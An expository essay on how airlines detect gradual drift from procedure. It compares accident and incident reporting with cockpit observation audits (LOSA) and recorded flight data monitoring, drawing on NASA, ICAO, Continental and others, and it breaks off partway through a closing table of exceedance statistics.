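# Monitoring normal operations to detect drift before accidents

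## Why accident and incident reports miss gradual departures from procedure

Normal operations monitoring is the systematic collection of data on routine work in which nothing has gone wrong. Airlines do it mainly by having trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and by analyzing the data that aircraft record on ordinary trips. They added these methods because the older sources of safety knowledge, chiefly accident investigations and the reports staff file after incidents, are poor at picking up slow changes in how people do everyday work.

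One airline's standard operating procedure (SOP) for preparing to arrive shows the difficulty. When the pilot flying the aircraft called for the "In-range" checklist during the descent, the other pilot was supposed to work through a set sequence first, which included turning on the seat belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure flags. That pilot was then supposed to read the checklist, which repeated the first two items as a second check but left out the instrument scan. In most cases the pilot skipped the sequence and went straight to the checklist. The pilot still turned on the seat belt sign, but checked the pressurisation only once and did not scan the instruments.

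*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study for NASA, describes this shortcut. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the jump seat, the spare seat in the cockpit, and tried to note every departure from procedure, however slight. Across all the checklists that work this way, he saw pilots merge the two steps 48 times, and in one of those cases someone corrected it.

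It is hard to see who would report this. The pilot who skipped the sequence has saved a little time and seen nothing go wrong. No alarm sounds, and the controller on the ground has nothing to notice. In a magazine article on the same flights, Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, explain that many people find it difficult to make themselves check the same thing carefully twice in a short time, and that a pilot may regard the second check as a waste of attention. An incident report needs an incident, and here there is none. (That is an inference from how the shortcut works, since nobody has counted the reports that pilots did not write.)

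### Three accounts of drift

Drift is a gradual, usually unnoticed movement of everyday practice away from the written procedure or from earlier safety margins. Staff can break a rule without losing any margin, and they can also lose margin while following the rules. Drift happens over time, but Berman's flights show the gap between practice and SOP at only one point, so they cannot show whether crews once did both steps and gradually stopped doing the first, or never adopted the procedure. Dismukes and Berman suspect that the procedure may not work well in real flying conditions.

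The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the phrase "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had been damaged on previous flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review started from what the last one had accepted, so NASA's official standard of safety loosened in steps that each looked small. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* adds that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so one more did not look like the danger signal it seemed afterwards. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, Vaughan found that the managers broke no rules and were conforming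 to norms that had shifted.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years. Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adopted the idea in its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018). The manual's causes of drift include equipment that does not behave as predicted, procedures that people cannot carry out as planned, and learning from experience, so some drift is improvement. Accidents tend to bring practice closer to written procedure, but only temporarily. Baron, an aviation safety consultant, describes an airline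 that had procedures for safe shift handovers but did not use them, then tried to return to them immediately after an accident. He expects organisations in that position to drift again over time.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) argues that workers use the freedom their instructions leave them to find the way that takes least effort, while managers push towards the way that costs least. Daily work varies at random, but these two pressures gradually move it towards the boundary of acceptable performance. In his account, nobody sees this happening because hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so a breach of one layer has no visible effect. One person's real safety margin also depends on how far people in other departments have already relaxed their own precautions. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling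 Problem*, reproduced the behaviour he described, which is good evidence that his account is internally consistent but doesn't show whether it applies to any particular airline.

The checklist shortcut looks most like Snook's kind of drift, and the likely motive is Rasmussen's pull towards less effort. An observer who compares practice with the current SOP will find this drift on the first day. In Vaughan's kind, the organisation rewrites its standards to match its practice, so the observer will need old records to detect the change.

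### What each source of safety data leaves out

In its manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), ICAO argued for observing normal flights through a programme of the same name. According to ICAO, crews balance safety against production, meaning the need to run the flight economically and on time, and every production system pushes people towards the limits of safe operation. Crews usually strike this balance well. If successful compromises far outnumber failed ones, accident and incident reports cover only a small and unrepresentative sample of the work.

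Accident investigation is the clearest case, since it looks only at flights on which the compromise failed. ICAO compares it to an autopsy, which can identify a disease but cannot show how common the conditions behind it are among the living. Dismukes and Berman cite a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that inadequate monitoring or challenging by pilots played a role in 84% of the major airline accidents it attributed to crew error over a 12-year period. On its own, that figure is very weak evidence of how much a lapse raises the risk, because it leaves out how often monitoring lapses on flights that land safely. Berman recorded 391 monitoring deviations in 60 flights, or about 6.5 per flight. The two counts use different definitions, so one should not be divided by the other.

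ICAO considers incident reports more useful than accident reports because they reveal weaknesses before the system breaks down. But pilots describe the visible error in jargon ("busted an altitude"), and their explanation of its causes may be wrong. A more serious problem, according to ICAO, is that crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures and badly designed equipment, the shortcuts become normal, and people do not report what is normal. ICAO calls this normalization of deviance, although what it describes is closer to Snook's drift than to what Vaughan meant by the term. Even a pilot who is willing to report may have no way of knowing that a flaw is worth reporting if they have only ever worked with flawed equipment.

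An examiner watches crews on training and check flights, and ICAO says their behaviour there is "by the book". A simulator session has no passengers to deliver and no schedule to keep, so crews have less reason to compromise on procedure. Some studies also suggest that crews handle more of their errors in simulators. On the flights in Berman's study, crews or others corrected 18% of deviations, whereas a simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli found that crews detected and managed 63% of errors. Part of the gap arises because Berman counted trivial slips that others would have ignored. An earlier set of cockpit observations on ordinary flights, which counted fewer minor slips, gave a figure of 36%.

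An observer in the jump seat may also change how crews behave. ICAO tries to prevent this by promising crews that nothing they do will have consequences for them, but the promise may not remove the effect entirely. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights Berman observed, although pilots normally take turns, and Dismukes and Berman wonder whether some captains took the controls because they had learned that someone would be watching. The crews still made 899 deviations in front of him, and they ordinarily make more if his presence made them more careful.

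Surveys are inexpensive, and they can show whether staff disagree about how to use a procedure or doubt that management will act on their concerns. They mostly collect perceptions, so ICAO considers them open to the same weaknesses as reports. Pilots cannot describe in a questionnaire a lapse they never noticed. Berman watched pilots complete a checklist item that required them to look at two separate panels before answering "Set and checked". Some looked at only one panel and gave the full answer, and he and Dismukes suspect that many pilots who made this kind of slip did not know they had left anything out.

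The remaining source is flight data monitoring (FDM), the routine analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. American airlines call it flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). It shows how often and where aircraft exceed preset limits. Suppose an aircraft is too fast on the approach, the final stretch of the descent towards the runway, and the crew lands when they could have made a go-around (given up the approach and climbed away). The recording will include the speed and the landing but not the reason, which might be a late instruction from the controller or a first officer who noticed and kept quiet. Nor would it reveal the missing instrument scan, because looking at a dial does not move a switch. ICAO still regards these data as valuable and underused, and expects them to help show where practice is moving towards the limits.

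### How far the claim about incident reports holds

The premise about incident reports is the most important of these, but ICAO offers no data for it. ICAO argues in its manual that it "stands to reason" that normal practices will not appear in reports. That claim is too strong without qualification.

Some shortcuts are reported because they set off a warning. Dismukes and Berman mention numerous reports to the ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation, from crews who abandoned a take-off because of a warning that critical controls were not properly set. Any checklist habit behind those cases may have gone unreported for years, but the warning gave the crews an event to report. Shortcuts may also be reported when they are new, or new to somebody. A pilot who arrives from an airline that insists on the two-step check may well find the one-step version odd enough to mention.

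Conspicuous slips seem much more likely to be corrected. On Berman's flights, someone corrected 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control and 14 of 18 errors on the panel that directs the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications, where one pilot should have confirmed a setting and did not. These figures measure correction rather than reporting, and Berman could not tell whether a colleague had missed a deviation or let it pass. But people can't report what they haven't noticed, so reports will tend to include conspicuous slips and leave out checks that have stopped working without anyone noticing. Rank probably makes this worse. First officers picked up 12.1% of the deviations that captains made while flying, while captains picked up 27.9% of those that first officers made. Newcomers are the most likely to find a local habit strange, but because they are often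 junior, they may also be the least likely to say so.

ICAO's argument depends only on a weaker premise, which still holds, that reports of a shortcut become rarer as the shortcut spreads. When complaints about a practice stop, people who manage safety by counting reports therefore can't tell from the count whether the practice has ended or everyone has adopted it.

### Why accident investigation is still necessary

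ICAO would keep accident investigation. It concedes that if airlines monitored only normal operations, defining unsafe behaviour would be "a task without a frame of reference". An observer can count departures from the SOP without learning which of them are dangerous. Rasmussen doubts that written instructions are a reliable standard for judging behaviour, and points out that civil servants can strike by working to rule. Dismukes and Berman mostly avoid the word "error" for a similar reason. The deviation they saw most often, 137 times, was a late or missing call that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and they allow that a busy pilot may sometimes be right to delay the call. In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome except some weakening of the safeguards.

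Observers need to know about accidents to rank the deviations on such a list. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation selector in the manual position, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died. On one of Berman's 60 flights, also in a 737, the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and the crew then ran two checklists that covered those settings without noticing. These errors add only a handful of deviations to the total of 899, and an observer who didn't know about Helios would have no reason to rank them above the 137 deviations involving altitude calls.

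## Observers in the cockpit: the Line Operations Safety Audit

Observers in a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) record the threats that crews face, the errors they make and how they handle both. The programme began because managers at Delta Air Lines did not know in 1994 whether pilots used any of their new training in crew resource management on ordinary flights. The training taught pilots to share information, divide up the work and check one another. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by the audit's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues, reports that the managers could judge only from simulator sessions and line checks (flights on which an examiner assesses the crew), so they asked researchers at the University of Texas for help.

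Within three months, observers from the airline and the university had watched more than 450 scheduled flights from the jump seat. They described each phase of the flight in writing and rated the crew on leadership, communication, workload and how well the pilots checked each other. Delta used the results to choose the focus of its course. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines then ran similar audits.

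The first observation form dealt only with teamwork. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, explain that the researchers then added errors to the form, with space to note who made each one, whether anybody noticed and what resulted. Errors made little sense without the conditions in which they happened, so the researchers also added the outside difficulties that crews faced. Continental Airlines held the first audit with this full form in 1996, though the FAA, the American aviation regulator, dates the work with Continental to 1997. The airline learned that it had problems with its checklists and no clear guidelines on when a crew should give up an approach. It set up committees to work on these problems, put all its pilots through a one-day course, and repeated the audit in 2000.

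### How observers code a flight

The full form uses a scheme called threat and error management. A threat is an event or error that the crew did not cause but must deal with to keep the flight safe, such as a thunderstorm or a wrong fuel figure from ground staff. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from crew error and clearly reduces safety margins.

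In an invented example, the first officer is flying the descent when the controller changes the landing runway and clears the crew down to 5,000 feet. The captain reprograms the flight computer in a hurry and sets 4,000 feet. Under the SOP the first officer should compare the new setting with the clearance, but is busy with the chart for the new runway and says "checked" without looking. The aircraft descends through 5,000 feet, and the first officer notices at 4,800 feet and climbs back.

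| Event | Code | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late change of runway | Threat (air traffic control) | Captain reprograms the computer in a hurry | Mismanaged, because it led to an error |
| Captain sets 4,000 feet | Error (aircraft handling, automation) | None | Additional error |
| First officer says "checked" without looking | Error (procedural, cross-check) | None | Undesired aircraft state |
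| Aircraft below 5,000 feet | Undesired aircraft state (vertical deviation) | First officer climbs back | Recovery |

If the first officer had checked the setting and corrected it, the observer would have recorded the captain's error as trapped, with an inconsequential outcome. If instead the controller had said 4,000 feet by mistake and the crew had set that altitude, the aircraft would have been just as low. But under ICAO's definitions the observer would have recorded a threat and no undesired aircraft state, because the crew made no error. The rate of undesired aircraft states therefore measures how often crews reduce safety margins, so it understates how often margins are reduced overall.

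"Mismanaged" also has a narrower meaning than it seems to, because it describes only what an error led to, regardless of how the crew responded. If a crew never notices an error and nothing follows from it, the crew has not mismanaged it.

### An audit from start to finish

Once management and the pilots' union have signed an agreement that protects the crews, each side lists possible observers, and the airline invites the people on both lists. Klinect and colleagues want most of them to be ordinary line pilots, whom crews find less threatening than examiners. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that grew out of the Texas project and runs audits for airlines, usually adds two or three retired pilots who have observed at other companies. The observers train for about five days, with two days in the classroom, two on trial flights, and a last day reviewing their coding together.

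On the day of a flight, the observer asks the crew for permission and tries another crew if that crew refuses. The observer then sits in the jump seat and makes brief notes in a pocket notebook, speaking up only about a safety concern. Writing up a flight can take three or four hours, so the Collaborative tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. The record contains a narrative of each phase, a list of threats and errors with their outcomes, and ratings of the crew, but no names, flight numbers or dates.

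Analysts read the narratives and check the coding. Three to five people from different parts of the airline then join them at what the developers call a data-cleaning roundtable, where they compare every recorded threat and error with the company's manuals. If an observer recorded a missed callout that no written procedure requires, for example, the group deletes it. This keeps observers' personal ideas of good flying out of the data. It also hides the kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA, because once an airline drops a check from its manual, the group no longer counts skipping it as an error.

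The airline receives a report of about 60 pages that compares its fleets with one another and the whole airline with unnamed others. ICAO advises the report's author to present the facts and hold recommendations until people have had time to digest those facts. The airline then chooses its targets, makes changes and ideally repeats the audit two or three years later. *State of the Art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a review for the French civil aviation authority, puts the cost at roughly €350,000 per campaign, and an airline needs two campaigns to measure progress.

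Airlines do not always act on good data. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department ran a cockpit audit on its own. The findings were valid, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not very receptive. A later audit succeeded, largely because all the departments and the union had shared control of it from the start. Klinect, who by then headed the Collaborative, told a conference in 2013 that many airlines pass the results to people who are already overloaded. "There's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data," he said (Werfelman, 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*).

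### What the pooled audits show

The Collaborative keeps the data from its audits in a shared archive. Merritt and Klinect report on the 25 audits from 2002 to 2006. In 4,532 observations, observers recorded 19,053 threats, 13,675 errors and 2,589 undesired aircraft states, an average of 4.2 threats and about three errors per flight. About 80% of flights had at least one error, and about a third had an undesired aircraft state (5% of all flights had an unstable approach).

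Crews did not notice or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. About 25% of all errors were mismanaged, meaning they led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. So even if crews responded to none of the mismanaged errors, at least 20% of all errors drew no response and had no recorded consequence. These errors are the most relevant to drift, because a crew that skips a check and lands normally has learned nothing that would make it do the check next time.

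About half of the errors were procedural, but these made up less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Aircraft handling errors were a third of the total and three quarters of the mismanaged ones. Checklist errors were the most common procedural error but accounted for only 5% of mismanaged errors. That low share is not a reason for airlines to worry less about checklists, because a checklist mostly protects against rare conditions. Leaving out the pressurisation item has no effect unless somebody has left the selector in the wrong position, as happened before the Helios flight, and an archive of a few thousand flights may not contain a single such case.

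The airlines in the archive volunteered, paid for the audit and had a working relationship with their pilots, so they may well be better run than the average airline. The FAA's circular *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) encourages the audits but does not require airlines to share what they find.

By the end of 2013 the archive had grown to more than 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines. Klinect said nearly all the flights included some crew error, compared with about 80% in the earlier figures, while the share with aircraft deviations or unstable approaches was about 35%, much as before. Errors may have risen without a similar rise in undesired aircraft states. But observers may have learned to notice more, and different airlines had joined, so the two sets of figures are poor evidence of drift across the industry.

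### Departures that crews make on purpose

Observers also record intentional noncompliance, when a crew deliberately departs from the SOP. They found at least one case on 49% of the flights in the 2013 archive. The most common kinds included omitting altitude callouts, performing checklists from memory and continuing an approach when a go-around was mandatory. Klinect treats the rate as a measure of how far an airline's crews have drifted from its written procedures.

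Crews who intentionally departed from procedure also made more unintentional errors. Flights with no intentional noncompliance averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one case averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. Mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states also increased with noncompliance. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so it is unlikely that the less compliant crews simply had harder flights.

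Deliberate shortcuts do not necessarily cause the other errors. A strict observer will record more of both kinds, and an airline with clumsy procedures will probably have more of both. The coding rules may also contribute. Klinect gave the example of a crew that misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, which observers would code as one intentional error. Crews who make many slips are therefore more likely to end up in the intentional group. Klinect said of this way of judging intent, "It's not perfect, but it gets us close." About 20% of the intentional errors were mismanaged, slightly below the 25% for all errors in the 2002–2006 audits. Deliberate shortcuts seem no more dangerous than ordinary errors, and they may be most useful to an airline as a sign that something else is wrong with the flight or the procedure.

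The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command has used the figures in this way. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell (2024) analyzed 700 of the command's cockpit observations from 2019 to 2023. Observers recorded intentional noncompliance on 40% of flights, but a mismanaged case on only 10%, and these rarely led to an undesired state. Most cases concerned checklists or the division of work between the two pilots. The command treated them as evidence of flawed procedures, and the analysis led it to simplify checklists and change some procedures. Merritt and Klinect similarly say that a high rate of intentional noncompliance often means an airline has too many procedures.

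### What Continental's improvement proves

Continental's second audit established the method's reputation. Don Gunther, a captain who managed human factors training at the airline, reported that approaches that failed to meet its stability criteria fell by 70% between 1996 and 2000. Checklist use and overall crew performance also improved.

ICAO gives more detail for an unnamed airline, which may well be Continental. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of approaches that missed the criteria fell from 34.2% to 13.1%, and checklist errors fell from 25% to 15%. The share of errors that crews caught rose from 15% to 55%. These figures come from only 100 flight segments. If each of the two audits covered 50, the fall of 21 percentage points in bad approaches has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Chance alone probably does not explain the fall, but it could be small or very large.

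The criteria also changed between the two audits. ICAO says the second audit used stricter ones, which would make the improvement more impressive. But it also says the airline replaced the "perfect approach" parameters in its old SOPs with defined tolerances, which should have made it easier for an approach to pass. Without both sets of criteria, an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from changes in flying and how much from changes in the criteria.

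Even if a fall were measured with identical criteria, its cause would be uncertain. The airline revised checklists, set new limits for approaches and retrained its pilots at about the same time, and no comparison group of pilots went without these changes. Pilots also learned in training what the first audit had found, so they knew what the next observer in the jump seat would be looking for. ICAO can partly answer this last concern, because the airline's FDM data showed a similar decline in 1998. The recorder runs with or without an observer on board, so crews probably weren't flying better only because they were being watched. The data still can't show which of the changes worked, or whether approaches would have improved anyway.

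IranAir's audits raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Darby (2012) reports in *Drawing the Line* that the airline's first audit, in 2009, found errors on 94% of flights, and that after changes to procedures and training, a second audit showed improvement in every category of error. The improvement could be the result of successful training, but it could also have occurred because the second group of observers was more lenient or because crews were more careful in front of them.

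### How much fifty flights can show

ICAO advises airlines that observing about 50 randomly selected crews in a large fleet will provide "statistically valid data". It accepts about 30 in smaller fleets, with more risk of a wrong conclusion, and treats samples of fewer than 25 as case studies. Whether 50 is enough depends on what the airline wants to know.

If a problem occurs on 5% of a fleet's flights, the chance that an audit of 50 independent flights will include none with the problem is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With 30 flights the chance is 21%, and with ten, the minimum for each fleet at IranAir, it is 60%. For a problem that occurs on 1% of flights, the chance is about 61% even with 50 flights. These figures assume that the observer always recognises the problem, so the real chances of missing it are higher.

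Fifty flights are enough to find common habits. If half of all crews perform a checklist from memory, an audit of that size will usually estimate the share to within 14 percentage points, which is close enough to justify acting on it. Measuring change takes many more flights. An airline would need about 435 in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting that a problem had fallen from 10% of flights to 5%, but the 25 audits in the 2002–2006 archive averaged 181.

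Regional Express, an Australian airline formed from the merger of two regional companies with different habits, ran a small audit to find the remaining differences in cockpit practice, which formal checks usually do not reveal. In *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit*, Eames-Brown (2007) describes how six observers made 57 observations of 30 crews in April and May 2005. Four were the airline's own pilots, who made 51 of the observations. Every flight had at least one threat, and the average was 4.9. Bad weather and air traffic control each caused threats on 54% of flights, and problems with loading, fuelling and other ground work did so on 46%. Observers also interviewed 23 of the crews during the cruise, asking among other things how ordinary flying differed from training.

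The airline then reviewed its training and checking, and built a database to compare the results of pilots' checks. Eames-Brown did not publish the error results, so readers can't judge whether these were the right responses. Thirty crews is also a small sample, and dividing them by former employer would have left at least one group below ICAO's minimum of 25. No other turboprop airline was in the archive yet, so the audit compared the airline with operators of large jets. A high number of threats might therefore only reflect a different kind of flying.

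A first audit like this one is a snapshot, as Berman's flights were, and it can't show drift until somebody repeats the measurement. Even two audits can miss a habit that comes and goes in the years between them. In *Continuous vs. Snapshot LOSA*, the Collaborative now also describes a continuous audit, which provides a constant stream of observations. That would be much better for detecting drift, as long as the observers and the standard stay the same.

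### The objection to counting errors

All of these figures depend on observers deciding that something was an error. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), the safety researcher Dekker argues that this makes them a poor guide to safety. His title comes from a deliberately absurd calculation, which divides accidental deaths by the number of people in each group and makes American doctors appear 7,500 times as dangerous as gun owners. The calculation leaves out what the two groups are doing.

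Dekker describes an experiment by Hollnagel and Amalberti, who sent pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers to watch other controllers at work. Although both kinds of observer had learned the same method for counting errors, they recorded different numbers and types of error, and very few errors appeared in both sets of records. The controllers being watched said that both were wrong, because the apparent errors were deliberate ways of dealing with problems the observers had not foreseen.

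Joseph and Moulin raise a similar difficulty about cockpits. A crew that leaves an error alone may have judged it harmless and be saving its attention for something else, but the observer will record a failure to respond. They think only a conversation with the pilots afterwards could establish why the crew didn't act. Like Dekker, they also point out that the error categories overlap. In the 2002 version of the scheme, an observer could code a wrong altitude in the flight computer as either a procedural error or a lack of proficiency. By 2006 the developers had reduced the main types to aircraft handling, procedural and communication errors, and this mistake clearly belonged under handling. Dekker would probably say that the change refined the method but kept its basic assumption.

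Defenders of the audit can reply that observers train together and that the roundtable checks every error against the airline's own SOP, so the results don't rely on one observer's opinion. Merritt and Klinect describe this process in detail, but they give no figure for how often two observers record the same errors on the same flight. Hollnagel and Amalberti's result calls that agreement into question. Totals do depend on how strict the observer is. Berman's strict count came to about 15 deviations per flight, five times the archive's average.

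One of Klinect's own examples shows what each side gets right. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, but never told the controller. The observer coded an intentional speed deviation. On Dekker's view, this label misses the point because the captain was trading one safety rule against another. But controllers assign speeds to keep aircraft apart, and this one did not know the aircraft was flying more slowly. Someone who asked only the captain would have heard about a sensible decision. The observer's narrative preserves both the captain's reason and the failure to tell the controller, which are lost when deviations are only counted.

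Dekker's objection therefore applies more strongly to using total errors to rank airlines or declare one safe than to tracking a single, well-defined action, such as whether the pilots compared the altitude setting with the clearance. If observers apply the same definition each time, a steady bias in their judgement will distort the measured rate but have much less effect on the trend, which is what would show drift.

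### Recording what goes well

Critics of error counting also want to know how crews keep flights safe. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites studies in which pilots had to step in to manage equipment malfunctions on about 20% of flights. The narratives from the original audits do describe what crews did well, and ICAO wanted airlines to use the best examples in training, but the coded data are mostly about threats, errors and their consequences.

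American Airlines has gone further with its Learning and Improvement Team. According to the airline's *Trailblazers into Safety-II*, the team began work in 2018 and its first members came from the airline's LOSA observers. ("Safety-II" is the idea that safety research should study why things usually go right.) The team's observers record behaviour under four headings: learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. They note, for example, when a pilot asks the other for input or delegates a task to even out the workload. American Airlines (2021) told a pilots' union conference that the team had observed 96 flights by February 2021 and had also interviewed pilots. In a later report, the airline says it created the team in 2022, which may refer to a more formal start. It describes the team as separate from LOSA and intends to combine the two sets of data.

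Other organisations are taking a similar approach. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation, now has a set of resources called Learning From All Operations. Aviation Week reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA are using language-processing software on pilots' debriefings to find how crews anticipated problems and coordinated their response. In debriefings, pilots give their own reasons for what they did, which Joseph and Moulin found missing from LOSA.

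Ninety-six flights are enough to try out a coding scheme, but too few to show that recording good work prevents accidents. These observers also have to make judgements, and Dekker concedes that it is debatable whether the alternatives he prefers are any more real than errors. Anyone looking for drift has a further reason to keep the older method alongside the new one. A crew that merges two checks to save time during a busy descent may appear to be adapting well, and on most flights it will be, but only a comparison with the SOP will show that a check is missing.

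## Recorded flight data: how airlines analyse routine flights

The average audit in the LOSA archive covered 181 flights. FDM can cover most of an airline's flights year-round without an observer in the jump seat.

British Airways and TAP Air Portugal pioneered the method in the early 1960s, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). It spread slowly. The Flight Safety Foundation found about 25 airlines with such programmes in 1993, and a British study counted about 70 in 2002. Recorders, software and specialists cost money, and some airlines worried about how else the data might be used. The United States ran a demonstration project in the mid-1990s, and by June 2004 the FAA had approved 14 programmes.

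ICAO made monitoring an international standard from January 2005 for commercial aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg, which includes most jet airliners. The United States kept its programme voluntary. The FAA promises not to use data from approved airline programmes for enforcement, except over criminal or deliberate acts. Stuart Matthews, then head of the Foundation, thought many airlines would never start monitoring unless the FAA required it, so he favoured a requirement, provided the law protected the data. Edmond Soliday, who had spent five years persuading United Airlines to set up its programme, feared that a requirement would lead to enforcement and that pilots would begin to "manage the disc" instead of the flight.

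### From one flight to a changed procedure

Suppose an airliner descends through 500 feet on its approach at 22 knots above its target speed, then lands without trouble. The flight is invented, but the handling of its data follows guidance from the Australian regulator CASA, in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), and the European regulator EASA, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025).

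Sensors send speed, height, engine thrust, flap position and many other measurements along the aircraft's digital data lines, and a quick access recorder stores a copy. The recorder can hold thousands of parameters and staff can download its data easily, but it has no crash protection, unlike the flight data recorder that investigators look for after an accident. Near the gate, it sends the data to the airline over a secure wireless link. On older systems, somebody has to carry the memory unit by hand.

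Software on the ground converts the raw data into knots and feet and checks them against many conditions. A few are simple limits, such as the maximum speed for flying with the flaps extended. Most combine several conditions, because a speed that is normal at 5,000 feet is far too high at 500. The airline in this example counts an approach as too fast if the aircraft is more than 15 knots above target at 500 feet, and grades the exceedance as medium above 20 knots and high above 25. This flight was 22 knots above target, so its exceedance is medium. EASA warns airlines not to treat these grades as levels of risk. An extra 22 knots may matter much more on a short, wet runway than on a long, dry one.

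An analyst then validates the event by deciding whether it was genuine and abnormal. A sensor may have failed, or the crew may have correctly added a few knots for gusts that the software's target speed did not account for. Validation does not establish why the event happened. Since this event was genuine, the analyst passes it to the gatekeeper, the only person who can identify the crew and ask them about it. The pilots explain that the controller asked them to keep their speed up until four miles from the runway.

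One crew's explanation proves little, so the analyst looks for a trend. If fast approaches are four times as common at this airport as elsewhere and cluster in the evening rush, the arrival procedure is a more likely cause than any one crew. The airline might ask the controllers to assign lower speeds, or tell its pilots to refuse late requests. The analyst then tracks the rate of fast approaches to see whether the change worked. CASA also advises airlines to check whether they have merely moved the risk elsewhere. For example, crews who slow down early might force the aircraft behind them to go around.

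Any of these steps can fail through neglect. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), European guidance had set no minimum performance for collecting, processing and analysing the data, and no minimum set of risks to monitor. New guidance from December 2025 sets both, but it applies only after two years. An operator with 20 or more aircraft should have valid data from at least 80% of its flights, and a smaller one from at least 60%. Either should process at least 80% of the flights it collects within 22 days, or before the same aircraft has made ten more flights, and validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 days of detecting them. These figures come from the text for offshore helicopters, which repeats the aeroplane text except where the type of aircraft matters. An aircraft that stops supplying data could still fly unmonitored for months, because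 the operator has 120 days to repair it.

### Changes that followed from the data

In one of several cases published by NBAA, the American association for business aviation, an operator found that crews had extended the flaps above about 20,000 feet twelve times in a year, ten of them at the same Central American airport. The gatekeeper learned from a captain who often flew there that the company had been loading extra fuel before departure so that it could buy less on arrival. Controllers then slowed the heavy aircraft for traffic, and crews extended the flaps to stay safely above stalling speed. The company reduced the extra fuel, and the events became much less common. The main cause was the company's decision about fuel, but an analyst who had only the recordings would have suspected the pilots' technique.

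In another case, pilots reported a jolt on an overseas runway. Spikes in the recorded vertical acceleration showed where the bump was, and two other operators confirmed the location. The airport then closed the runway and repaired it.

NBAA's third example shows a habit that no report would have revealed. Over four months, a company's data contained nine events in which an aircraft was well below the electronic glidepath in the last 200 feet of descent. Company records showed that one pilot, with 38 years' experience and more than 14,000 flying hours, had been flying in seven of them, but he remembered none. A few days later he realised that in good weather he followed the electronic path down to about 500 feet and then switched to the guidance lights beside the runway, which at his home airport mark a slightly lower path. He and the gatekeeper agreed that the aircraft had never been unsafe,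 but that following the electronic path all the way down was better.

NBAA published these stories to encourage its members to adopt monitoring, and the stories include no rates from before and after each change. They are good evidence that the data can lead to a specific repair, but they don't show how often this happens. In all three, someone also had to supply information that the recorder had not captured.

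### Why averages can reveal drift before exceedances do

Airlines can use the same recordings to count exceedances and to study how a measurement, such as the speed at 500 feet, is distributed across all flights. EASA and CASA recommend doing both, because the distribution can show a trend before any flight reaches a limit.

Suppose speed at 500 feet averages 5 knots above target, with a standard deviation of 5 knots, and the limit is 15 knots above target. The limit is then two standard deviations above the average, so if the speeds follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 flights exceed it.

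If the average rises by half a knot, the limit is only 1.9 standard deviations away, and the expected rate rises to 2.9%, or 29 flights in 1,000. Chance alone typically moves this count by about five in either direction, so an analyst who sees 29 exceedances has little reason to think anything has changed. The average is much steadier, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5/√1000, or about 0.16 knots. A rise of half a knot is about three standard errors, which chance would produce less than twice in a thousand tries. The airline would need about 6,200 flights to get equally strong evidence from exceedances.

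Once the average has risen by 3 knots, about 8% of flights exceed the limit and either method easily shows the rise, but by then practice has already changed a lot.

This advantage depends on all crews drifting together. Suppose instead that most crews fly as before, but 2% of flights, perhaps those into one difficult airport, now pass 500 feet at about 20 knots above target speed. The average rises by only 0.3 knots, but the share of flights over the limit nearly doubles.

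| Change in practice | Rise in average speed | Share of flights over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.3% |
| Every flight 0.5 knots faster | 0.5 knots (3.2 standard errors) | 2.9% (1.3 standard errors) |
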